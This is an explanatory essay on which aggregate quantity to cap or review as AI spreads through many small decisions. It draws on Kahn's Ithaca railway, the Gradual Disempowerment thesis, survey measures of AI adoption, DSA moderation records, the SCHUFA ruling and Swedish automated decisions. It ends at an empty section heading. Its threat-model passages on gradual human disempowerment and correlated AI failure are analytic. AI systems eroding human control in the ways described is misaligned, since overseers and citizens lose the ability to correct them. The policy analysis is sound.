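# Which quantity to cap or review when AI is adopted step by step

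## Why decide a total, and how to judge a candidate quantity

An aggregate limit on artificial intelligence (AI) applies to a total that results from many separate decisions to use AI, such as the share of a sector's decisions that AI makes. Most AI regulation applies to one system or one use at a time. An aggregate limit can be a cap (a maximum that nobody may exceed), a floor (a minimum that somebody must keep) or a review trigger (a level at which a legislature or regulator must take a collective decision). Candidates for the total include the decisions that AI makes, the human supervision behind them, how well people still understand the work, dependence on a single supplier, jobs lost and computing power.

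The case for such rules starts from how AI spreads. A hospital buys software that sorts incoming referrals, a bank lets a chatbot answer complaints, and thousands of other organisations each hand over one more task. This is incremental adoption, the spread of AI through many small decisions that nobody makes with the total in mind. Each decision may be sensible for the people who make it, but enough of them together determine how much of medicine or banking runs on AI, even though no single one does. Economists have known this pattern since the 1960s and usually illustrate it with a railway.

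### The trains to Ithaca

In the 1950s a passenger line served Ithaca, in upstate New York. The trains ran in all weather, but they were slow and uncomfortable, and people who could travel by car, air or bus usually did. Revenue fell short, and the railway closed the line in May 1959. As Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts, the commuters were dismayed, although their own choices had caused the closure.

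Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, drew on the case in a 1966 essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His title became the name for separately reasonable choices that add up to a result the choosers would have rejected. Kahn traced the problem to a mismatch of size and time: each traveller decided about one trip, while the railway added up those trips to decide, once and for years ahead, whether to run trains at all. Travellers valued having a train available when snow closed the airport, but the railway's total left this out because they had no way to pay for it. The airline and the bus company took the traffic in good conditions and left the railway to carry people in bad weather. Since one ticket more or less would not have saved the line, no traveller had a reason to consider its survival when choosing how to travel.

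Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each choose x, their choices add up to a large decision X, equal to 100x, even though the same hundred people might not have voted for X. Each choice of x over y is also a small vote for eliminating y, though people choose on the assumption that y will remain available. In a later book on regulation, he proposed a test in which each inhabitant asks how much he would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains. If the pledge exceeds what he actually spent on fares, the closure was to that extent a market failure. Kahn's evidence that it did exceed it was his own introspection, so the Ithaca case illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence that it operated there.

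Kahn claimed only that the sum of small decisions *may* differ from the total people would choose. Usually nobody minds the difference. No one votes on how many bakeries a city has, for example. A total seems to deserve a separate decision when people value something that their individual choices don't reflect, especially if it is hard to restore.

Some environmental losses have both features. *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) describes how the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half their marshland between 1950 and 1970. Landowners and local authorities converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time, and no one planned the overall loss. Odum thought the public would probably have chosen preservation if asked. In Florida, drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami, added one at a time, damaged the Everglades.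 They reduced the flow of surface water into the national park, though nobody had chosen that result.

The quantity to decide is the one that the small decisions leave out, which is not always the easiest to count. On the New England coast, that quantity was the area of marsh that would remain, and a surveyor can measure it in acres. In Florida, wells and canals are easy to count, but the ecological damage depends on the flow of water, and a limit on the number of wells would let each owner pump more from the well he has. At Ithaca, tickets and car trips were easy to count, but the decision left out was whether a train would still run in February. A cap on car trips would not have guaranteed a train, since the drivers might have taken the bus. A public vote on a subsidy could have put the question directly to voters.

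Odum saw strengthening the higher levels of government as the apparent remedy, but he was not hopeful about it. He observed that large agencies get entangled in their own red tape and leave decisions to the lower levels by default. Even when the right total has been identified, there may be no body able to decide it.

### What people fear from incremental adoption

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of what the small decisions about AI might leave out. It argues that people could lose control of their societies even if AI capability never jumps suddenly and no AI system seeks power.

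Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, buying, boycotting and striking. These institutions also need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and officials, and armies need soldiers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is much of the reason institutions serve people, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent. They argue that as AI replaces human labour and thought, the dependence weakens, and so does the incentive to keep people prosperous and represented. Their nearest historical parallel is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil revenue rather than taxes and can therefore be less responsive to its citizens.

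Competition drives the process. A company that insists on strict human oversight risks losing ground to a rival that lets AI decide, and governments face the same pressure from other governments. As in Kahn's argument, every manager may be right to automate, given what the others are doing, and may still dislike the combined result. But the stakes are different in kind. The commuters of Ithaca lost a railway but kept the votes and wages with which they could have organised an alternative, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* the small decisions also take away people's means of making larger ones.

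Three distinct harms follow from this account. The first is loss of influence over institutions, which can happen even while people live comfortably. The economy grows and elections continue, while politicians increasingly rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. The second is irreversibility. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before it does, so fewer and fewer people could take the work back. Attempts at repair can also shift the problem elsewhere. If the state redistributes the wealth that AI produces, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. The third is that workers lose income and bargaining power. Unions lose leverage because AI is an alternative to their members, and an employer may be able to use this in a wage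 negotiation before dismissing anybody.

A further fear, that many users will fail together, comes from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rather than *Gradual Disempowerment*. In a survey of possible routes to catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) suggest that failures may become correlated where essential institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision pipelines. For example, five hundred banks whose loan officers once made different mistakes can all make the same mistake on the same morning if they rely on one model. This harm can occur without job losses or a lasting loss of control, and might occur even if the banks could end their dependence on the model within a year.

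All four harms are predictions about mechanisms. Kulveit and colleagues reason mainly from economic incentives and historical parallels. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a conceptual analysis and caution that many scenarios of this sort rest on capabilities nobody has demonstrated or on conditions that may never arise. They also argue that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, an objection that applies to every quantity a regulator might count. People may delegate a great deal to AI and still keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system they use, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. If that is right, a high share of AI decisions is at most a warning sign, and the harm begins when people lose these ways of taking back control.

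Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure the process. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), what proportion of companies' big decisions AI "primarily" makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth divides between industries that rely heavily on AI and those that centre on people. For culture, they would compare how much widely consumed content comes from people and from AI, and track how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems become. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how far traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

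Several of these quantities are proxies, which people measure because they cannot measure what matters directly. Nobody can directly observe whether citizens are able to follow the law, so people measure the complexity of legislation instead. Other quantities are hard to apply, though they look more direct. Suppose a board spends ten minutes approving an acquisition that an AI system found, valued and drafted. No existing definition settles whether AI "primarily" made that decision. Spending is easier to measure because payments leave records, but the records do not show whether anyone supervised the payments.

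The paper also leaves open where the limits should lie. Its questions for further research include how to distinguish AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, and at what thresholds the loss of influence becomes critical. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measures of how far AI carries out their research and development, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither has proposed levels at which those measures would trigger limits. A long list of things to monitor does not yet give a public body a total to decide. A quantity suitable for that purpose must be measurable, resist gaming and track at least one of the harms.

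### Can anyone measure it?

A figure is measurable here if two competent people who count the same thing at the same time get roughly the same answer. The count of American firms that use AI shows how demanding this standard is. It comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which is nationally representative and which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Few statistics on AI adoption are collected with better methods.

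From September 2023 to October 2025, the survey's one question on current use was whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. The share of firms answering yes was 4.6% at the start of 2024, according to a data review by Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, and rose to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose to 17%. In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Alexander Bick and his co-authors attribute the jump to the new wording, which let firms count AI they used for marketing, administration or finance.

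Even with the reworded question, the adoption rate depends on how it is measured. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees. In Europe, where the main survey covers eight specific AI technologies and any business purpose, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. Bick and his co-authors had applied this relationship to American data from early 2025 and projected a rate of 34%, twice the rate later measured with the reworded question. They suspect that fewer firms answer yes to one general question with a few examples than to a list of specific technologies.

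| What the figure counts | Share of US firms |
|---|---|
| Use in producing goods or services, late 2025 | about 10% |
| Use in any business function, just after the change of wording | 17% |
| Use in any business function, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same period, each firm weighted by its employees | 32% |
| Projection for any purpose from European data, early 2025 | 34% |

Suppose a law required Congress to hold a review once 15% of firms used AI. In October 2025, the trigger would have been far off. In November, the survey result would have passed it, although nothing in particular had happened inside the firms. If the survey had weighted firms by employment, the review might have come much earlier. A lobbyist who wanted to delay the review could have made a respectable case for the narrower survey question without falsifying anything.

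Adoption can still be measured if the survey wording stays fixed. Under one wording, the rate in the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) stays between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Firms also seem to predict their own behaviour reasonably well. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that around 9% of firms said at the beginning of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and that actual adoption at the end of June was in line with this. A regulator could therefore have some months' warning before a trigger, but it has to define adoption first and keep that definition fixed.

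A harder problem is that a "yes" can cover very different uses of AI. Goldschlag compares a business whose workers need AI to make what customers pay for with one that has only automated its customer service. The survey counts each business once. Somebody worried about loss of influence would rather know the delegation share, the fraction of a defined set of decisions or tasks that AI carries out. Measuring it requires counting decisions instead of firms, and so agreeing on what counts as one decision.

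### Can the people who report it game it?

Gaming means changing the reported figure without changing what it was meant to represent. It is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The law is popularly stated as: a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Before the target exists, the figure and what it represents move together, partly because nobody has a reason to change one without the other, and the target gives people that reason.

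A hypothetical case shows how easily a capped quantity can stop reflecting what it is meant to measure. A benefits agency makes 10,000 decisions a month, and software makes 8,000 of them with no human involvement, so the agency's delegation share is 80%. Parliament caps the share at 60%, so the agency must move 2,000 decisions a month from the "automatic" column to the "human" column.

The agency could do this honestly by having a caseworker open each file, read the evidence and reach a view, which takes five minutes. For 2,000 files that comes to about 167 hours, roughly a month's work for one full-time employee. Or the software could go on producing the same decisions while a caseworker clicks "approve" on each. At five seconds a click, the 2,000 files take under three hours. Real review takes sixty times as long, but the agency reports 60% either way, so readers can't tell from that figure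 which it did.

The agency could also leave the 8,000 automatic decisions alone and lower their share by counting more steps as decisions. If it starts counting a clerk's confirmation that a form has arrived, and records 3,334 of these a month, the total rises to 13,334 and the automatic share drops to 60%, though no applicant's case has gone any differently.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more value any limit on AI sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around it, and that companies may delegate authority to AI even against the spirit or the letter of the law. In the invented agency, clicking is worth about 164 hours of wages a month. For a bank or a software company, the gain could be a large part of the payroll. A quantity can therefore look reliable while it is only a statistic and become unreliable once a cap makes compliance expensive, so good past data are weak evidence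 that it will stay reliable under a cap. It is more useful to ask what the easiest way to change the figure would be, and whether an outsider could tell.

### Does the harm fall when the figure falls?

Even a measurable, honestly reported quantity can be the wrong one to choose. A quantity passes the tracking test if lowering it (or, for a floor, keeping it up) reduces at least one of the four harms: loss of influence, irreversibility, many users failing together, or workers' loss of income and bargaining power.

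If 3% of the software's decisions at the agency are wrong, 60 of the 2,000 applicants whose files move to the human column would get the wrong answer from the software. A caseworker with five minutes per file might catch 40 of these errors, while one who just clicks through will catch hardly any. So the same fall of twenty percentage points in the share of AI decisions can come with a real improvement for applicants or with none. The change could even do harm if the caseworkers who now read 2,000 routine files used to spend that month on the few hundred difficult ones, because the worst mistakes would then get less attention.

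Harm can also grow while the figure stays the same. Suppose every benefits agency in a country holds its delegation share at exactly 60%, but over five years they all move to the same supplier's model. They are still within the cap, but a single fault can now affect all of them. Or suppose two agencies are both at 60%, but one still employs people who know how to process a claim by hand and the other has closed that department. Only the first could reverse its decision to delegate, even though both report the same figure.

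Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at individual users. They are concerned with harms that build up over many interactions, such as a slow weakening of independent judgment, without any single bad answer that an inspector could find. They argue that an organisation creates a blind spot when it treats what it can easily count as a complete account of safety. Counting small failures also does not fully measure accumulation, because the order of events matters and a later correction can undo an earlier error. Their evidence is mostly about social media, and they present the extension to AI as a set of mechanisms to investigate. It still suggests that anyone choosing a total should be somewhat cautious about assuming that the sum of incidents measures the damage.

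Much of what the delegation share misses concerns oversight, for which Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, provide usable definitions. They write about research inside AI companies, but the terms carry over to a benefits agency. To have oversight of a process, in their sense, is to understand it and to exercise informed control over it, for instance by checking outputs for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including people, time, expertise and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight that is needed and the oversight that is actually achieved:

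oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Capacity does not appear in the formula, because an organisation can have it and leave it unused, to save money or through negligence. As a crude measure, suppose that oversight can be counted in hours and that each of the agency's 8,000 software decisions deserves five minutes of checking. Demand is then about 667 hours a month. Two trained reviewers give the agency a capacity of 300 hours. If they only click through 2,000 files, they achieve at most three hours of oversight and the gap is about 664 hours, yet a rule on capacity alone would still be met. The agency could cut the gap to about 367 hours by letting them work properly. If it dismisses one of them instead, this month's gap does not change, but the agency loses half its ability to close the gap later, and a rule on the gap alone would not cover that loss.

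Chan and colleagues track changes in demand rather than set an absolute level, because people disagree about how much delay and expense a given amount of assurance is worth. The five minutes per file in the example is one such judgment, and a different figure would give a different gap.

More automation can widen the gap by producing more output than people can check, or by depriving staff of the hands-on experience they need to notice errors. It can also narrow the gap if the AI makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaced, leaves detailed logs, or frees staff from routine work so that they can supervise. Chan and colleagues propose metrics for these quantities and stress that no single one is enough. A cap on the delegation share is based on the assumption that less automation means a smaller gap. In the agency, this is true only if the caseworkers read the files instead of clicking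 through them.

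## The share of content moderation decisions made automatically

The benefits agency in the example knew exactly how many decisions its software made. Few real organisations publish the data needed to calculate such a figure, but since September 2023 the largest social media companies in the European Union have had to, under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms. The data cover content moderation, which includes removing posts, making them harder to find and suspending accounts. For every such decision, the company must file a record that states whether it used automation. The eight largest platforms file more than half a billion of these records in six months, which makes the DSA a large-scale, working attempt to measure a delegation share. The law doesn't cap the share or require a review when it reaches a certain level.

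### Two counts of the same decisions

When a platform restricts something that a user has posted, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must set out the kind of restriction, the facts and the legal or contractual ground for it, any use of automation, and how the user can contest it (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025, *Trading nuance for scale?*). The platform also sends the statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. In each record, the platform marks whether software detected the material and, in a separate field, whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated. Anyone can download the records and divide the number of fully automated decisions by the total.

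The other count comes from the transparency reports, in which each platform adds up its own decisions. Online services must publish a report at least once a year, and the largest platforms twice. Each company chose its own format and labels until a common machine-readable template took effect on 1 July 2025. The first reports to use it cover the second half of that year and were due in February 2026. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), the template's categories now match those in the database, so outsiders can check the reports against the database at scale. Unlike the database, the reports also include error rates for the automated systems.

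Both counts describe the same decisions, so they should agree. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) tested this in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act*. They downloaded all 630 million statements that Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube filed for the second half of 2025 and compared them with the same companies' reports.

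The platforms differ widely in how they use the automation fields. TikTok processes 91% of its statements by fully automated means. Meta's Facebook and Instagram mark no decisions as fully automated, although they describe extensive automated moderation in their reports. Pinterest's records combine manual detection with a partially automated decision in 99% of cases, but its report shows very high use of "solely automated" means.

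X, formerly Twitter, marks practically all its decisions as manual and dates them to the day the user created the content. Nearly all of these records concern synthetic media. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) had already called this combination implausible in X's earlier records, because people have great difficulty spotting deepfakes in large numbers, let alone on the day they are created.

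The two sources also disagree about how many decisions there were. The comparison below covers own-initiative actions, Trujillo and colleagues' term for cases where the platform enforces its own terms and conditions without waiting for someone to report illegal content.

| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
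| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| YouTube, advertising | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

The reports contain about 794 million actions in total, and the database contains about 625 million. X accounts for 21 million of the difference because it files statements only about illegal content and omits the actions it takes under its own rules.

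Trujillo and colleagues then compared the proportion of automated actions in the two sources. To allow for different labelling habits, they counted partially automated decisions as automated. With so many records, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so they measured the size of the difference with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions p₁ and p₂:

h = |2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂|

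The value runs from 0, when the proportions are equal, to π (about 3.14), when one is 0% and the other 100%. For YouTube's advertising it is 1.5, which proportions of 10% and 77% would give. Yet YouTube's database records and its report agree almost perfectly on the number of advertising actions.

Facebook's difference is small when partially automated decisions count as automated. This suggests that much of what Meta reports as automated elsewhere is labelled "partially automated" in the database. Pinterest still has the largest difference, which is puzzling because merging the two labels should have raised its database share to about 99%. The difference would make sense if the comparison also required software to have found the content, because Pinterest marks nearly all its detection as manual.

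Earlier studies found many of the same contradictions. Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million statements that the same eight platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024, and concluded that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. X already reported only manual moderation in the database while acknowledging automated tools in its transparency reports. Tessa and colleagues compared the database's first 100 days with 100 days ending in October 2024. X still marked 99% of its decisions as manual, and the small change between the periods was not statistically significant.

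The database is a poor guide to the trend in automation, even for platforms whose labels are believable. TikTok filed 54% of the statements in Papaevangelou and Votta's sample but only 27% of those from the second half of 2025. If it had marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated in both periods, its contribution to the combined share of the eight platforms would have fallen from 49 percentage points to 24. A cap on the combined share might then have appeared to work, even if neither TikTok nor any other platform had changed how it moderates.

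### What counts as one automated decision

Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, which stricter checks on the files could reduce. For example, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported error rates by country when the template asked for them by language. But much of it comes from questions that careful people could answer differently, starting with what counts as one decision. Suppose a moderator bans an image and software then deletes 9,999 copies of it from other users' pages. The platform could count one human decision (0% fully automated), 10,000 decisions of which software made 9,999 (99.99%), or 10,000 partially automated decisions that all go back to one human judgment (0%).

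The median Pinterest decision comes 372 days after the user posted the content, and the platform filed about two statements for every monthly user, four times its rate in the early days of the database. Trujillo and colleagues find the increase odd and offer no cause. Sweeps through old copies might explain both figures, though other practices could too.

If every copy counts, a single sweep can change the automated share for a whole month. On 21 July 2024, YouTube issued an unusually large number of decisions against advertisements for restricted types of business. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) found that software made all of them, unlike YouTube's usual decisions. Ten weeks later there was another surge, this time against fraudulent advertising, and the paper found that YouTube had marked all of those decisions as manual, which also differed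 from its routine days. One batch of adverts could therefore trigger a review based on the monthly share, or prevent one.

The denominator matters as much. TikTok's report contains about 90 million more own-initiative actions than the database does. If people had taken all of the missing actions, TikTok's true automated share would be about 60% instead of 91%, and if software had taken them all, it would be 94%. The proportions in the two sources are similar, so the 91% may be roughly right. For LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube's user content, the database holds less than 4% of the actions in the reports, so a share calculated from it is weak evidence about the rest.

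The automated share also depends on whether partially automated decisions count. TikTok and Pinterest together filed 338 million statements. About 46% of these concerned fully automated decisions, and at least 95% concerned decisions that were fully or partially automated. Trujillo and colleagues say that platforms interpret "solely", "partially" and "non-automated" differently, and ask the Commission for more explicit definitions. The line is hard to draw because people contribute at different points. "Partially automated" could mean that a moderator confirms each removal, checks a sample afterwards, or only labelled the examples from which the software learned.

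### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that national or EU law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Article 22 doesn't limit the total number of automated decisions, so a bank that meets the conditions of an exception could automate all its lending. But to apply it, courts must settle when a decision signed by a person was really made by software, and anyone who wants to measure a delegation share must settle this too.

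The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered part of that question in December 2023, in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's ability to repay. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal how it weighted the factors, which it considered a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

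The German court that heard her case saw a gap in this arrangement. If only the lender makes a decision, SCHUFA has no duty to explain its calculation, and the lender has that duty but cannot fulfil it because it has never seen the calculation. The CJEU agreed that the law must not leave such a gap. It held that the scoring is itself an automated decision insofar as clients such as banks give the score "a determining role" in granting credit, according to its press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

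Under the ruling, anyone counting automated decisions has to check whether the outcome depended on the person involved, rather than just whether a person took part. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to a bank, a loan officer signs every reply, and 990 of them are refusals. None of these decisions is automated if a signature is enough to make a decision human, but practically all of them are under the SCHUFA test. Suppose another bank buys the same scores but refuses only 550 of 1,000 similar applicants, because its officers also look at savings and employment. The score is then one factor among several, and the decisions are probably human.

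This share is closer to what people fear about delegation, but it is harder to measure. Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, points out that the same score may be a decision at one bank and only an input at another. SCHUFA must inform people before it processes their data, and at that point it may not know how a client will use the score. Employers and insurers also use credit scores. To calculate SCHUFA's delegation share, a regulator would therefore have to collect the outcomes from its clients.

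As in the benefits agency, officers who review cases carefully can agree with a score as often as officers who just click through, so frequent agreement does not prove that officers have stopped thinking either. The rate of agreement can identify suspicious cases, but somebody then has to look at how the work is done.

### Swedish agencies and automation without AI

Government agencies avoid some of the difficulties platforms have in counting decisions, because they have to register formal acts such as tax assessments and benefit awards anyway. For example, the Swedish National Audit Office surveyed 13 central government agencies for *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020). The agencies had made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Of these, 137 million (93%) went through processes with some automated decision-making, and 121 million (82%) were fully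 automated.

In 2019, AI made none of the decisions at the 13 agencies. Swedish agencies have automated decisions since the 1970s by translating the law into fixed rules that a computer applies. For example, a rule might grant parental benefit if the child is under a certain age and the parent has days left. Anyone who can read the code can check such a rule against the statute. If the concern is that nobody can follow or correct what the system does, 121 million of these decisions may be less worrying than a few thousand made by a model whose reasoning no official can reconstruct. A cap on AI decisions would not have affected Sweden, but a cap on all automated decisions would have severely restricted a practice that began decades before the problem the cap was meant to solve.

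Papaevangelou and Votta note that platforms mostly identify terrorist and copyrighted material by hash-matching, in which software compares a digital fingerprint of a file with a list of known ones. Judging whether a comment is hateful may take a trained model and a human reviewer. The database field for automated decisions does not distinguish between a matched fingerprint and a model's judgment.

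The Swedish figures are from 2019, and a count of decisions would miss one way AI has been used since then. *Automatiserat beslutsfattande inom offentlig förvaltning*, a law thesis (Hentschel Lund, 2024), reports that the Swedish Social Insurance Agency uses machine-learning tools to check parents' claims for days spent caring for a sick child and flag possible fraud to staff. If an official then decides the case, the decision counts as human, even though the tool influenced which claims got a second look. A family that the tool never flags may not come before an official at all.

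### Gaming without a cap

The two counts contradict each other even though platforms have little to gain from distorting the automated share, since no fine or review depends on it today. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that companies produce the two counts through separate internal procedures. They rated X the worst of the eight platforms for its database records but among the best for its reports, and took this as a sign that different teams were responsible.

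A cap would give companies a reason to exploit this confusion. The easiest way to comply would be to mark decisions as partially instead of fully automated, and while the boundary is so vague, a company could do this without plainly lying. Relabeling could change the figure a lot in either direction. Facebook and Instagram together filed 38% of the statements for the second half of 2025. If Meta had marked all of its decisions as fully automated, the combined share of the eight platforms would have been 38 percentage points higher, without any change in what happened to the posts. A company could also lower its automated share by filing a separate statement for each copy when a person made the original decision, and a single statement for the whole batch when software did.

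Outsiders would catch some of this. Researchers know that X's records are unreliable because they compared the database with the reports, and such a check is valuable in any scheme that relies on self-reporting. But it only detects differences between the two, so a company that relabelled its decisions the same way in both places would pass. The records also don't link to the posts concerned, so outsiders can't judge whether a person really made a given decision. Tessa and colleagues place some hope in another part of the DSA, which gives approved researchers access to data inside the platforms.

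Enforcement has been slow to change the records. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly because of its lack of transparency. The comparison by Tessa and colleagues extends almost a year past that date and found no improvement. The data also arrive late. In the second half of 2025, half of X's statements reached the database more than 30 days after the decision. TikTok's median delay was over 17 days, and it filed nothing on 36 days.

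### Errors and appeals

If a high automated share went with bad decisions, it would be a useful warning, and a regulator might accept the measurement problems. The platforms' new reports contain figures that could be used to test this. Precision is the proportion of items flagged by the software that break the rules. Recall is the proportion of rule-breaking items that the software catches. Trujillo and colleagues describe how five platforms use the "fully automated" label, and the table gives both figures for each platform.

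| Platform | Decisions marked fully automated | Reported precision | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Pinterest | about 1% at most | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| Instagram | none | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Facebook | none | 96.0% | 52.0% |
| X | almost none | 99.8% | 98.7% |

TikTok and Pinterest are at opposite ends of the scale for automation but report nearly the same error rates. Facebook and X both mark almost none of their decisions as fully automated, but Facebook reports that its software misses almost half of the offending material, while X reports that its software misses hardly any. These five self-reported cases show no sign of a connection between automation and error, but they can't rule one out.

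The error rates are also questionable. For user content, YouTube reports an accuracy of 98.9%, a precision of 86% and a recall of 0.15%. Accuracy is the proportion of all items, including harmless ones, that the software classifies correctly. If the three figures describe the same set of items, about 10,800 of every million break the rules. The software catches 16 of these, misses the other 10,784 or so, and flags two or three harmless items by mistake. Its accuracy is still about 98.9% because nearly everything on the site is harmless. A recall that low would mean that the software hardly works, yet Papaevangelou and Votta found that YouTube relies mainly on automated detection. The figure seems at least as likely to result from an unusual definition or a mistake in the report.

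Appeals offer a measure that depends less on the platforms' own tests. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal complaint systems in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. Independent settlement bodies, which users can turn to instead of going to court, reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

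The 30% reversal rate applies only to decisions that users contested, presumably because many of them had good grounds. The eight largest platforms filed 630 million statements in half a year. If that pace held for two years, 50 million reversals would be about 2% of their statements, and a smaller share if the decisions of all other platforms were included. Neither 30% nor 2% is the error rate, because many users never appeal a wrong decision and a platform may reject a justified complaint.

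The greater difficulty for the tracking test is that the Commission's total does not separate automated decisions from human ones. The reported precision and recall cover only the software, and there are no matching figures for the moderators. Someone would have to compare the two on the same posts to find out whether moving decisions from software to people would reduce errors. Comparing their reversal rates would be unfair to the moderators if platforms pass them the difficult cases. The auditors found that the Swedish agencies monitored the correctness of their fully automated decisions only to a limited extent, so although Sweden had an unusually exact figure for the share of decisions it delegated, it knew rather little about how many of those decisions were wrong.

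### Whether a lower share would help

Lowering the share could do harm. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026), an essay mostly about risks, concedes that AI advice can improve low-quality decisions and widen access to expertise, especially where human professionals are unavailable or too expensive. It argues that any assessment must always specify what the AI is better or worse than, for whom, and under which institutions.

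The Swedish auditors made such a comparison and found that automation had given people faster decisions without raising administrative costs. It had also made treatment more equal, since every case now passes through the same automatic checks. The auditors criticized the agencies' controls, but still recommended that the Swedish Transport Agency consider automating more of its decisions on learner's permits, which a cap would have ruled out.

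On social media, human moderators are also slower than automated systems. Papaevangelou and Votta found that automation was associated with faster enforcement, and that TikTok's median time to enforce a decision on manually detected content in France was more than 30 days. The difference may partly reflect harder cases. But if a platform met a cap by handing routine removals to moderators, some threats and frauds would probably stay online longer, and the moderators would have less time for posts that need judgment. How much this matters depends on how many errors the moderators would correct in exchange, and nobody has published that number.

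The argument so far concerns only the quality of decisions. People who worry about gradual loss of influence can reply that a system may make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still leave them with less control. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno define delegation as adopting an AI recommendation in a consequential decision with little independent checking, comparison of alternatives or thought. Someone who delegates in this sense can get a better result and still lose the habit of deciding. They also draw on a concern known as algorithmic monoculture, that society may be worse off when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, even if it makes each of them more accurate individually. Error rates measured one decision at a time would still show an improvement. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that there is not yet enough evidence to say how widespread delegation in this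 strong sense is, so error rates omit this loss of control, but its size has not been established.

In content moderation, the reply is right about error rates but gives little support for capping or reviewing the automated share. The Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions, and the rest concerned content reported as illegal. Precision and recall therefore measure how faithfully software applies rules that a company wrote. Users would have no more say over those rules if the software scored perfectly on both measures, or if human moderators made every decision.

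The automated share may still partly reflect how much discretion moderators have lost. A moderator who finds a rule absurd can object to it or apply it leniently, much as Kulveit and colleagues' soldiers can refuse an order, and there is less room for this as software takes over. But a moderator who has to follow the software's recommendation also has little of this freedom, and the database would record the decision as only partially automated. Users' influence depends more on whether they can get a wrong decision changed. The number of appeals decided by someone with the authority and time to reverse the original decision would measure this better than the automated share.

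## The share of AI research done by AI

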